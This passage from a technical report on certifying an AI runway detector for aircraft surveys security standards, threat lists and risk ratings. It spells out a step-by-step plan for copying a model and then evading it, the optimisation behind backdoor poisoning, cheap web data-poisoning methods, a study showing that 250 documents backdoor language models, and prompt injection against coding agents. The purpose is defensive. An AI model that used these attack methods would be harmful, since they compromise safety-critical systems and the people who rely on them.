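ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (TR 104 222, July 2024) surveys defences against poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and data extraction. It is a technical report and sets no requirements. For each attack, ETSI distinguishes defences that change the model from those that add something around an unchanged model. The distinction matters in certification because changing a frozen model means verifying it again. Most of the research the report cites dates from before 2022, so its content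 isn't much newer than that of ENISA's report.

ISO/IEC 27090 will be international guidance on security threats to AI. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC used its definitions of data poisoning and model theft in prEN 18282, a draft standard for the AI Act.

That draft comes closest of these documents to what an assessor would want. CEN-CENELEC sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and to limit their consequences. The draft has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, on adversarial testing and on what the tester should assume about the attacker's knowledge. CEN-CENELEC also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal.

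Those criteria may be of limited use. The clause on acceptance criteria begins on the same page as four other headings, so it is probably too short to contain pass marks for different products. CEN-CENELEC also lets a provider use alternative measures where specific techniques are not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that has to serve every industry, but it means two products could conform with very different resistance to attack.

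| Document | Date and status | Level of detail | Testable criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* | December 2021; agency report | 13 threats and 37 controls, by pipeline stage | None |
| Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025; voluntary report | Definitions of attacks and mitigations | None |
| MITRE, ATLAS | July 2026 version; monthly releases | Individual steps of an attack, with mitigations and cases | None; maturity labels grade the evidence for an attack |
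| OWASP top-ten lists | 2023 draft for machine learning; later lists for language models and agents | Ten risks per list, with advice | None |
| NCSC and partners, secure development guidelines | November 2023; advice | Good practice in four phases | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard; winter 2025–26 | Requirements under 13 principles | Checks on what the developer did, not on how well the model resists |
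| ETSI, TR 104 222 | July 2024; technical report | Survey of defences by attack | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | Guidance on threats and responses | Guidance only |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Draft of May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 | Measures, tests and documents for each type of attack | Promised, but the draft may change |

For the runway detector, the applicant could reasonably use ENISA's table as the base, because EASA refers to it, and define each attack in NIST's terms. The applicant can then use ATLAS to work out the steps of each attack and the testing clauses of prEN 18282 as a checklist. The applicant still has to agree pass marks with the authority.

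### Matching the vocabularies

An applicant that uses several catalogues needs a crosswalk, a table showing which terms correspond. The matches below are approximate. ENISA's categories are kinds of attack, whereas many of MITRE's techniques are single steps in an attack, so one category often corresponds to several techniques.

| ENISA category | Pipeline stage | Asset attacked | Nearest NIST term | Nearest ATLAS techniques |
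|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Operation | The input, and through it the output | Evasion | Craft Adversarial Data; Evade AI Model |
| Oracle attack | Operation | Secrecy of the weights and training data | Model extraction; membership inference; data reconstruction | Train Proxy via Replication; Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Poisoning, including label modification | All except testing and evaluation | Training data, labels, weights | Data, model and backdoor poisoning | Training Data Poisoning; Poison AI Model |
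| Model or data disclosure | All | Weights, data, design information | Privacy attacks, where the leak is through the model | Discover AI Artifacts; Acquire Public AI Artifacts |
| Compromise of components | All | Libraries, tools, pre-trained models | Supply chain attack | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Denial of service | Operation | Computing time, availability | Energy-latency attack | Denial of AI Service |
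| Human error; unreported incidents | All | The development and support process | None | None |
| *Not in the 2021 list:* prompt injection | Operation | Instructions followed by a language model | Direct prompting attack; indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection |
| *Not in the 2021 list:* poisoned tools for agents | Development and operation | The agent's tools and permissions | Indirect prompt injection, in part | AI Agent Tool Poisoning |

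Prompt injection is an attack in which someone gives an AI system instructions that make it act contrary to its intended use. The instructions may be in the user's own input, or hidden in a document or web page that the system reads. Agents increase the risk because they can act on what they read. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an agent that makes decisions and completes tasks without continuous human oversight, and mapped the techniques that attackers use. ENISA probably did not foresee attacks on agents like these in 2021.

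The word "control" also causes confusion. ENISA uses it for any security measure. prEN 18282 uses "measure" as the general term and "control" only for a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack. An applicant who writes that it has "a control against poisoning" should say which sense it means.

Definitions of evasion differ more seriously. ENISA, like EASA, ties it to small perturbations, although in its own example someone projects images onto a house to make an autonomous car brake. CEN-CENELEC also limits an "adversarial example" to a small perturbation, but defines "model evasion" as altering the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the perturbation. That definition is better for the runway detector because it covers runway markings painted in a field.

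### Assets, entry points and access

Before applying a threat list, the applicant has to know what an attacker could reach. It lists the assets at each stage of the pipeline, where an attacker could get at them, and what access that would take. In the example, suppose the developer started with a public pre-trained network and paid an outside company to label the images.

| Stage | Assets | Entry points | Access the attacker needs |
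|---|---|---|---|
| Taking pictures | Images, camera settings, simulator scenes | The scene itself; simulator software | Presence near the airport, or a role at a supplier |
| Labelling and cleaning | Labels, rules for rejecting images | The labelling company and its software | An annotator's account |
| Training | Code, weights, training server | Downloaded libraries and models; developer accounts | Write access, or control of something the developer downloads |
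| Testing | Validation and test images, results | Data storage; test scripts | Write access to the test data |
| Conversion and loading | Converted weights, conversion tool | The tool; maintenance equipment | A developer's or mechanic's access |
| Operation | Camera images, boxes on the display, the unit itself | The view along the approach; the camera's data link; units removed from aircraft | Land under the approach, access to the aircraft, or possession of a unit |

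The attackers in the last row may need the least access. MITRE's definition of model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical environment where its data come from. For the runway detector, that environment includes farmland outside the airport fence. A conventional security analysis could easily leave out this farmland because it starts from networks and connectors.

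The applicant should also record what each attacker knows, because this can't be inferred from their access. A farmer under the approach path can put objects in the camera's view but may know nothing about neural networks. An annotator may know the image collection well but not which network the developer trains on it. Someone with no access might know from the developer's conference papers which public network the project started from.

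### The threat list for the runway detector

The applicant then decides, at each stage, which threats from ENISA's categories and the newer entries apply. It keeps excluded threats on the list, with the reason for each, so the assessor can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

| Threat | Category | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or false markings near the runway | Evasion | Include: needs no access to the aircraft |
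| Laser or other bright light aimed at the camera | No exact ENISA category | Include: can blind the sensor or distort the picture |
| Altered images on the link from the camera | Evasion | Include: share the analysis with the aircraft's general security assessment |
| Probing a unit on a workbench | Oracle attack | Include as a step towards evasion |
| Theft of the weights | Disclosure | Include as a step towards evasion |
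| Staged scenes while the developer takes pictures | Poisoning | Include: ENISA's stages start too late to cover it |
| Altered labels | Label modification | Include: an outside company writes the labels |
| Backdoor in the public pre-trained network | Poisoning; compromised component | Include: the developer did not control its training |
| Malicious code in a library or model file | Compromised component | Include: the developer downloads both |
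| Altered test images or results | No exact ENISA category | Include: could hide any of the poisoning attacks |
| Tampering during conversion or loading | Compromised component | Include: happens after most of the tests |
| Image designed to slow processing | Denial of service | Exclude for the network; include for the software that merges its boxes |
| Finding out whether an image was in the training set | Oracle attack | Exclude: no safety effect from the answer alone |
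| Prompt injection and poisoned agent tools | Not in ENISA's list | Exclude for the installed detector; include for development tools |
| Mistakes by staff | Human error | Exclude from the security list: learning assurance covers them |

Two of these decisions are split because they depend on where the system's boundary lies. The frozen network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so no image can slow it much. But detectors commonly propose many overlapping boxes, which separate software then merges. An image that produces thousands of candidate boxes could slow that software and delay the display, and an applicant who looked only at the neural network would miss this.

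Prompt injection is similar. The installed detector takes in pixels and returns a box, so it has no instructions that an attacker could override. But the developer's tools may be vulnerable. If a programmer uses an AI agent to write the training scripts, instructions hidden in a downloaded file could cause the agent to change those scripts. A labelling tool built on a language model might follow instructions written on a sign in the picture. Since IS-01 also covers the data sets, the applicant can't dismiss these attacks just because the aircraft carries no language model.

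The reason for excluding an attack should be a fact about the system's design. To exclude prompt injection, for example, the applicant might record that the installed software accepts only image data, cite the interface specification, and require a new analysis if a later version accepts text. Low likelihood is not a good reason at this stage, because the applicant hasn't assessed likelihood yet and an attack left off the list will never get a rating.

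### How probing prepares an evasion attack

MITRE's techniques show, step by step, how an oracle attack can lead to evasion. Suppose an attacker buys a detector unit from a dismantled aircraft and can connect a video source and read the results. An attack could then go as follows:

1. The attacker plays 50,000 pictures of approaches into the unit and records the box it returns for each.
2. The attacker uses those boxes as labels to train another network, a proxy that imitates the detector. MITRE calls this Train Proxy via Replication.
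3. On the proxy, the attacker searches for a ground pattern that moves the box away from the runway. In MITRE's terms this is Craft Adversarial Data.
4. The attacker tries the best patterns on the real unit and throws away those that don't work.
5. The attacker lays out the surviving pattern beside the approach path, where it may cause the detector on a passing aircraft to mark the wrong place. This is the evasion attack itself.

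Only the last step endangers an aircraft. If probing had been excluded because it does no harm by itself, the applicant might have tested the detector only against attackers who guess. The first four steps take place in the attacker's workshop, where neither the airline nor the manufacturer can see them. MITRE notes that this kind of offline preparation is hard to mitigate.

An attacker who knows which public network the developer started from may not need a unit, because it can use that network as the proxy. A pattern that fools one network may not fool another, and ENISA explains that this depends on the design of both. MITRE rates using an off-the-shelf proxy as feasible and copying a model through queries as demonstrated, so there is more practical evidence for copying. Destroying old units would therefore stop an attacker from copying the model from one, but not from using a public network.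 ENISA gives a similar warning about hiding information, since research has often shown that attackers can succeed with very little of it.

In the threat list, the applicant should record the two routes separately and link both to the painted pattern, so that a control that blocks only one route isn't mistaken for one that blocks the whole attack.

### What a catalogue leaves open

Neither ENISA's table nor ATLAS ranks threats by their effect on an aircraft. OWASP ranks its risks, but for software applications in general, so its order doesn't show which threats matter most during a landing approach. MITRE's maturity labels can look like a ranking, but they don't measure severity. A technique is labelled "Realized" if someone has used it in a real attack, regardless of how much damage it would do.

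The labels are also broader than they appear. Evade AI Model has the label "realized", but the uses MITRE describes are getting past malware detectors and fooling biometric login systems with deepfakes. These are real attacks, but they provide little evidence about whether a pattern on the ground would fool a network that sees the runway in many successive images, taken by a moving camera in changing light.

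Public incidents offer limited help because so many come from software distribution and online services. MITRE's examples of supply chain compromise include a tampered dependency of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, in December 2022, and an agent tool that stole users' emails. The first is directly relevant if the runway detector's developer uses PyTorch, but neither provides evidence about attacks on a camera in flight. There may be no such attacks to report yet, since no EASA approval of a comparable system has been publicly confirmed. An applicant should therefore not exclude a threat just because nobody has reported it.

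Nearly all the catalogues list evasion and poisoning, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they draw on much of the same research and on each other. ETSI was represented in ENISA's working group, ETSI's report cites an early NIST taxonomy, and CEN-CENELEC took definitions from the ISO draft. If researchers have overlooked a way to attack an aircraft camera, all the catalogues will probably omit it.

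The applicant can reduce this risk by also working backwards from the harm. It lists the ways the display could mislead a pilot, such as showing a box on a taxiway, showing no box, or showing one too late, and asks its camera engineers, pilots and maintenance staff how someone might cause each one. They know things about approaches, lenses and loading equipment that the catalogues don't include.

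## Rating each threat by its effect on safety

The threat list for the runway detector includes painted patterns, altered labels and tampered camera images, but it doesn't rank them. For each attack, the applicant works out what it could do to an aircraft and how hard it would be to carry out, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Aviation has a standard procedure for this, but it was designed for attacks on aircraft computers and networks, so several steps need adapting for a learned model.

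### The rules and their current editions

EASA took the wording of its 2020 security rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, directly from a committee that advised the FAA. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) reproduces the text. Under the rule, applicants must protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from intentional unauthorised electronic interaction that could harm safety. To do this, they identify and assess the security risks and reduce them as necessary. They also give operators instructions for maintaining the protections.

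The applicant has to consider systems separately and in relation to each other, because an attack can spread from one to another. If a manufacturer later connected the runway detector to the autopilot, the earlier threat ratings would no longer be valid. According to *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024), the rule places duties on equipment suppliers as well as aircraft manufacturers, and the detector's developer may well be a supplier.

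EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes the method that the agency accepts for meeting the rule. Applicants may propose another method if EASA agrees. AMC 20-42 relies on industry standards from two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA in the United States. ED-202 (DO-326 in the American series) describes the assessment process, and ED-203 (DO-356) provides methods for carrying it out.

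AMC 20-42 still cites ED-202A, which EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced in October 2024. The methods document, ED-203A/DO-356A, is still in its A edition, and EUROCAE's *ER-042 Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026), a set of clarifications from July, pairs it with ED-202B/DO-326B. EUROCAE had planned to publish a change to ED-203A by September 2025, so an applicant should check whether it has come out. AMC 20-42 mentions possible credit for earlier editions but not for later ones, so an applicant who wants to use ED-202B should get EASA's agreement first.

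The FAA has no equivalent rule in force. It has handled aircraft cybersecurity through special conditions since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787, and issued 68 of them between 2013 and 2022. In August 2024 it proposed replacing most of them with a permanent rule, also numbered 25.1319. In June 2026, the security-regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office. A month later, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, still described the rule as proposed.

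The delay makes little difference to the work, because the FAA says the rule would keep the substance of its special conditions. The agencies differ more in scope, because EASA also wrote security provisions for small aeroplanes and helicopters. The FAA proposes new ones only for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers its existing general rules sufficient for the rest.

### From a perimeter to a decision

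EASA calls the procedure a product information security risk assessment. For the runway detector, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The applicant draws a security perimeter around the system and writes down what it assumes about the people and organisations outside, for example that the airline locks its equipment bays.
2. It lists the assets, such as the camera images, the weights and the box on the display.
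3. It works out the attack paths. Each path becomes a threat scenario, which describes who attacks, where they get in, what they change and how the change reaches the display.
4. It identifies the threat condition, the effect on the aircraft or the people in it, and rates its severity on the scale that safety engineers use for failures.
5. It judges how hard the attack would be, taking existing protections into account.
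6. It combines severity with difficulty and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If so, it writes the justification. If not, it adds a control, checks how well the control works and rates the risk again.

The applicant repeats the last step until every remaining risk is acceptable. AMC 20-42 contains no table of acceptable combinations, because what is acceptable depends on the product's certification rules. EASA gives the example of a threat condition with a major effect, which may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. A detector could therefore pass in one aircraft but fail in the other against the same painted field. The applicant should agree the criteria with the authority before rating any threats, because it will be tempted to adjust them once it knows which threats fail.

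A supplier can also seek approval for the detector as a separate piece of equipment. The detector's security measures then come with the unit, but the credit the aircraft manufacturer can take for them depends on the risk assessment for the whole aircraft.

### Moving the perimeter back to the training data

The FAA's list of connections that can make an aircraft vulnerable includes maintenance laptops, airport networks, USB devices, satellite links and software that mechanics load in the field. All of these affect an aircraft that has already been built. An assessor who started from this list would place the developer's offices outside the security perimeter and assume that the supplier delivers the same software it tested.

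For a learned model, that assumption can be true and still not protect against a backdoor, because the supplier may deliver exactly the network it tested, with a backdoor that the tests never triggered. The Aerospace Industries Association complained about this gap in the existing standards.

The perimeter therefore has to include the 200,000 images, the labelling company's access to them, the training server and the public pre-trained network. It can reasonably stop where the applicant can no longer collect evidence. Other people trained the public network, perhaps on millions of photographs that the applicant will never see, so the applicant can leave that training outside the perimeter, provided that it treats the downloaded network as untrusted.

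Poisoning can fit the legal definition of an attack. The FAA defines intentional unauthorised electronic interaction as human action that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to information or system interfaces, or through their unauthorised use, disclosure, disruption or modification. An annotator has permission to open the images but not to falsify the labels, so deliberate mislabelling is an unauthorised modification. A poisoned public network can also qualify even though the developer downloads it voluntarily, because the FAA counts malware, which people also download voluntarily. The definition does not require the aircraft to exist at the time of the attack.

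### Whether paint and light count as electronic interaction

The FAA excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming from its definition. The scope of DO-356, as quoted by the engineering standards catalogue GlobalSpec, has a similar limit. It leaves physical attacks to aviation security, which is covered by Annex 17 to the international civil aviation convention. These exclusions create a problem for a system whose main input is a view of the outside world.

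Altering images on the camera's data link clearly qualifies as electronic interaction. Blinding the camera with a laser probably doesn't, because it works much like jamming, flooding the sensor until nothing useful gets through.

False runway markings in a field are the hardest case. They resemble a fake satellite navigation signal, which also gives an aircraft false information through a receiver designed to accept outside signals. The FAA names satellite navigation data as a possible source of vulnerability, so it doesn't exclude an attack just because the attacker never touches the aircraft. It also expects applicants to analyse external interfaces, and a camera can reasonably be called one.

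But the painter has no access to any electronic system, and a farmer can paint his own field without an airline's permission. In the ordinary sense of the words, the markings are a physical attack and fall outside the definition.

The FAA's reason for excluding physical attacks doesn't apply to the markings, though. The reason is that other agencies deal with people who get to an aircraft and damage it, for instance by cutting wires or contaminating fuel. Markings two kilometres from the airport damage nothing, and an airport guard would have no reason to look for them. If the security team leaves them to the guards, probably nobody will assess them.

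IS-01 reduces this risk in Europe because it is broad enough to cover the markings anyway. An American applicant has no such objective to cite. In either case, it is sensible to rate the markings with the other threats and ask the authority in writing which assessment should cover them. If the authority assigns them to the safety assessment, the safety engineers will need the security team's rating, because they have no failure rate for markings painted by a farmer.

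### Severity when someone chooses the moment

Severity ratings from the safety assessment can be too low for attacks, because they are based on an ordinary mix of weather and airports. A misplaced box, for example, might be rated minor because the pilots can see the runway and will ignore the box. But an attacker can wait for low cloud, when the pilots see the runway late, or choose an airport with a confusing layout.

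The attack may also mislead the pilots. A pattern computed to fool a neural network may look like meaningless blotches to a person, in which case the pilots remain a useful check. Full-size white markings that imitate a runway could fool both the network and the pilots, and they are easier to make because the painter needs no knowledge of the network. An applicant who considers only sophisticated attacks may therefore rely too heavily on the pilots to catch an attack.

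Any credit for the pilots should count only once. If the applicant lowers the severity because pilots will probably notice the error, it can't also list them as a barrier that makes the attack harder.

The severity scale describes the effect on one aircraft, but a backdoor is present in every aircraft that uses the same model. Markings at one airfield threaten the aircraft that land there, while a trigger that appears at many airports could affect the whole fleet in one morning. The scale has no category for effects across a fleet. The applicant can keep the single-aircraft rating and record beside it the number of aircraft that could be affected, so that the authority can decide whether to ask for more.

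### Difficulty instead of likelihood

The FAA expects applicants to analyse how likely someone is to exploit a vulnerability, while EASA refers to the potential for attack or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking. EASA's version is easier to apply to the detector because there is no record from which to estimate likelihood. GAO found no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft.

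A clean record can produce an impressive but nearly meaningless number. GAO reports that the FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, or about 160 million in ten years. If an event has not happened in N independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts its probability below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For an event that never happened in those 160 million flights, that limit is about 1 in 54 million per flight.

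The rule is valid only if future flights resemble past ones. Few if any past flights carried a learned runway detector, so hardly anyone had a reason to attack one. An attack that nobody noticed would also be missing from the record.

Difficulty can be judged from facts about the system. The applicant asks what access the attacker needs, what they have to know, how much skill and time the attack takes, and which barriers stand in the way. For the worked example, suppose the applicant and the authority have agreed on three grades:

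- Low: one person could do it in a few weeks with public tools and no special access.
- Moderate: the attacker needs inside access or months of specialised work.
- High: the attacker has to get past several separate barriers, including physical protection of the aircraft.

Suppose they have also agreed that a major threat condition is acceptable only if the difficulty is high, and that a minor one is acceptable at any difficulty. These grades and limits are invented, and a real authority might want stricter ones.

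### Three threats to the runway detector

The example also assumes that a misplaced box during an approach in poor visibility is a major threat condition, with no credit for the pilots, and that a missing box with a warning is a minor one.

| Threat | Severity | Attacker access | Existing barriers | Rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False markings or a pattern near the runway | Major | Land under the approach | None under the applicant's control | Major, low difficulty | Not acceptable: add a control and rate again |
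| Altered labels that plant a backdoor | Major, in every aircraft with the model | An annotator's account at the labelling company | Review of 500 random images; final test set | Major, moderate difficulty | Not acceptable: add controls on the data and rate again |
| Altered images on the camera's data link | Major | The aircraft's wiring | Locked equipment bay; dedicated cable; maintenance inspections | Major, high difficulty | Acceptable while the cable stays dedicated |

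The conventional attack would do no less harm than the others, but it gets the lowest risk rating because aircraft manufacturers have spent years protecting wiring and equipment bays. Nobody has done similar work to stop attackers from painting misleading markings on farmland.

The low rating for the markings partly reflects missing evidence. Fooling the detector throughout an approach may be hard, but the applicant can't claim that difficulty as a barrier until somebody has tested it.

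Suppose the applicant now adds a check that compares the box with the aircraft's position and an airport map. If the box is more than 50 metres from the mapped runway, the display removes it and warns the pilots. The markings are as easy to paint as before, but a box drawn around them 300 metres from the runway now leads to a warning, so the severity of the threat condition drops from major to minor.

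An attacker could still move the box by up to 50 metres without a warning, which is more than the width of many runways, and pilots would have to judge how much harm that could do. If the position comes from satellite navigation, the applicant also needs a new threat scenario in which someone both fakes the position and paints the field. The applicant can't take the rating for the fake signal from the FAA. GAO's second report titled *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published in September 2026, found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and countermeasures.

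### Two detectors and one attack

A second detector might seem a simpler control. Dmitriev and colleagues used two dissimilar networks for their sign reader, and safety engineers often duplicate equipment for the same reason. The probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 runway in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same runway is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

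Independence is a strong assumption even without an attacker. Suppose the detectors miss runways only in fog, 1 approach in 100 is foggy, and each detector misses 1 in 10 of those. Each still misses 1 runway in 1,000 overall, but both miss in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all approaches, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. EASA therefore asks applicants who rely on duplicated items to take care that they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that the items' errors are uncorrelated.

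That check could still miss the effect of an attack, because the errors usually come from ordinary images. Suppose an attack defeats the first detector with probability 0.8 and, when it does, also defeats the second with probability 0.4. Both then fail with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. These figures are assumed, but even if only 1 in 100 attacks that defeated the first detector also defeated the second, both would fail in 0.8% of attempts, 8,000 times the one-in-a-million figure.

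In another 48% of attempts, only the first detector fails, so the two disagree and the pilots can get a warning. Adding the second detector therefore reduces unannounced failures under attack from 80% of attempts to 32%, a factor of 2.5. For independent misses, the factor was 1,000. An applicant who used that figure in the security assessment would overstate the benefit by a factor of 400.

These percentages assume an attack has occurred, so they are not risks per flight. But even rare attacks would matter, because one attack in every 320,000 approaches would add as many joint failures as the independent misses cause.

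The least certain number is the carry-over probability of 0.4. Different designs and separate training data should lower it, but two networks trained on pictures of the same kind of runway may rely on the same features, such as long white edges. The applicant would have to measure it by building attacks against one detector and trying them on the other. A map check avoids part of this problem because it doesn't use the image.

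### How much assurance each control needs

Once the applicant relies on a control, a mistake in it becomes a safety problem, so the aviation standards assign security assurance levels (SALs). The Aerospace Industries Association describes them as analogous to development assurance levels. They are a way to ensure that developers leave as few vulnerabilities as possible, accidental or deliberate, in a control's design, implementation and verification. SAL 3 applies to more severe threat conditions.

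A development assurance level applies to a function or an item of software or hardware, and a SAL to a security measure. The runway detector and its map check could therefore have different kinds of level and need different evidence. The SAL also doesn't measure how well a control stops attacks, so a check developed with great rigour could still be weak.

EASA uses the same levels to scale its three security objectives. For each objective at each SAL, it specifies whether the applicant must satisfy the objective with independence, satisfy it without that requirement, or negotiate with the authority how to satisfy it. Independence normally means that someone who didn't do the work checks it. The scheme applies only in fields of aviation where security measures can have a SAL, such as product certification.

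The scheme is slightly circular. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies the security risks as rigorously as the SAL requires, but it learns the SAL only from the risk assessment. In practice, the applicant can make a quick first assessment, take the highest SAL that results, and repeat the work with the rigour that level requires. EASA doesn't explain what to do when a system has several measures at different levels, so taking the highest is a cautious choice.

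It is also unclear what a SAL would mean for a control on training data. Engineers know how to develop software more rigorously, but there is no agreed account of how an image review at SAL 3 differs from one at SAL 2, such as how many images the reviewers inspect or whether they may work for the labelling company. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for such graded assurance in 2024, including for the protection of training data. Without agreed grades, each applicant has to propose its own.

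### Attacker skill as an assumption with a date

Ratings of difficulty often depend on what attackers can't yet do, so the ratings can go out of date quickly. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In controlled cybersecurity tests, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete without human help has been doubling over months, not years, and the pace may be increasing.

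If the doubling time were six months, there would be ten doublings during a five-year aircraft project, an increase of about 1,000 times. The trend may not last that long. But a rating that assumes an attack requires rare expertise could be wrong before the authority approves the product, and is even more likely to be wrong after twenty years of service. The European Commission also expects criminals to obtain the most advanced capabilities more easily as openly available models improve.

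The tests concern attacks on computers, so they are most relevant to someone breaking into the training server or the labelling company. They do not directly measure how well AI can design a pattern that fools a camera. Much of that design work is programming, though, and it would be optimistic to assume that it will stay difficult.

The applicant can find fragile decisions by rating every threat again for an attacker with unlimited skill but the same access. The altered camera images keep their high rating because the attacker still has to reach a cable inside a locked bay. The altered labels drop from moderate to low if a capable program can break into the labelling company over the internet without an annotator's account. The painted markings were already rated low.

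Under this test, barriers based on access count for more than barriers based on skill. If a decision relies on an attack being difficult to carry out, the applicant should record that assumption, its date and what would prompt a review, such as a public tool that carries out the attack. EASA already expects applicants to assess threats they did not foresee in an earlier assessment, and applicants should also reassess a known attack that has become much easier.

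## Protecting training data, components and tools

Under the limits assumed for the runway detector, the applicant can't accept the risk that an annotator plants a backdoor by altering labels, so it has to add controls on the data and rate the threat again. Which controls are worth adding depends on how poisoning works and how many images an attacker would have to change.

### Four ways to poison the detector

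- Changed labels: an annotator leaves the picture alone but draws the box around the taxiway. If this happens only in pictures of one type of airport, the network may learn the mistake for those airports and stay accurate elsewhere.
- Altered samples: someone edits the pixels but leaves the label correct, for example by fading the runway markings so that the network learns to rely on the approach lights. A reviewer who checks only the boxes finds nothing wrong.
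- A backdoor with a trigger: the attacker puts the same mark, say a white square to the left of the runway, into some of the pictures and shifts the box in each of them. The network learns to shift the box whenever it sees the square.
- A tampered pre-trained model: someone changes the weights of the public network before the developer downloads it, or trained it on poisoned pictures in the first place.

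In its draft standard, CEN-CENELEC calls tampering with a pre-trained component "model poisoning" and distinguishes it from data poisoning. The distinction is useful because the developer can handle its own 200,000 images carefully and still start from a pre-trained network that has been tampered with.

A saboteur can change what a network does with far fewer incorrect bounding boxes than careless annotators would, because the saboteur's errors are all in the same direction. Careless errors vary in direction and largely cancel out during training.

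### The attacker's problem in two levels

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training, and the outer one is the attacker's choice of poison. The symbols are:

- D, the training examples the attacker leaves alone, each an image x with a label y
- P, the poisoned examples, of which the attacker can place at most m
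- θ, the network's weights, and f_θ(x), the box that a network with those weights draws for image x
- ℓ, the training loss for a single image
- L_A, the attacker's loss, which is small when the network does what the attacker wants

The developer trains on everything, without knowing which examples are poisoned:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in D and P.

The attacker chooses the poison with that training in mind:

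P* = the P, with at most m examples, that minimises L_A(θ*(P)).

For a backdoor, the attacker's loss has two parts:

L_A(θ) = average over ordinary images of [ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + λ · ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), t(x))].

Here T(x) is the image with the trigger added, t(x) is the false box the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the attacker values the false box compared with staying hidden. The first term is small when the network works normally on clean images, and the second is small when the trigger produces the false box.

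The developer's test set contains no triggers, so it measures only how the model behaves without them, and good results are no evidence that a backdoor is absent.

Solving the outer problem exactly takes a lot of computation because each candidate P requires retraining the network. But an attacker can skip the optimisation by adding a trigger to some training examples and labelling them with the desired output, so that the network learns to associate the two. Many experiments use this crude method, so their results may understate what a skilled attacker could do.

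### From a fixed share to a fixed number

Two image studies from 2017 established the basic attack. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face recognition system with about 50 poisoned samples, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign classifier to read stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. Part of the effect survived when they retrained the network for another task, so a developer who starts from a public network could inherit a backdoor.

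*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes two attacks on data collected from the web. The first, split-view poisoning, works because some large image collections are only lists of links. When a listed web domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures. Control of enough links to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and in one case cost $60. In the second, frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if a volunteer soon reverses it. An analysis that NSA cites found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

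Researchers did not know how much poisoned data an attacker would need to compromise a large model, but they had generally assumed it was a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a data set of 260 billion, and the attack would get harder as data sets grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500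 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, which made 72 models.

A poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The team compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

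With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both.

Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor, which switches the output from English to German, on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended largely on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chat model, that is, trained it further on a smaller data set. Fine-tuning is closer to what the runway detector's developer does with its public network.

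*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make one of today's leading models carry out a complex task like stealing data. The main experiment produced only gibberish, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones.

### What carries over to 200,000 runway images

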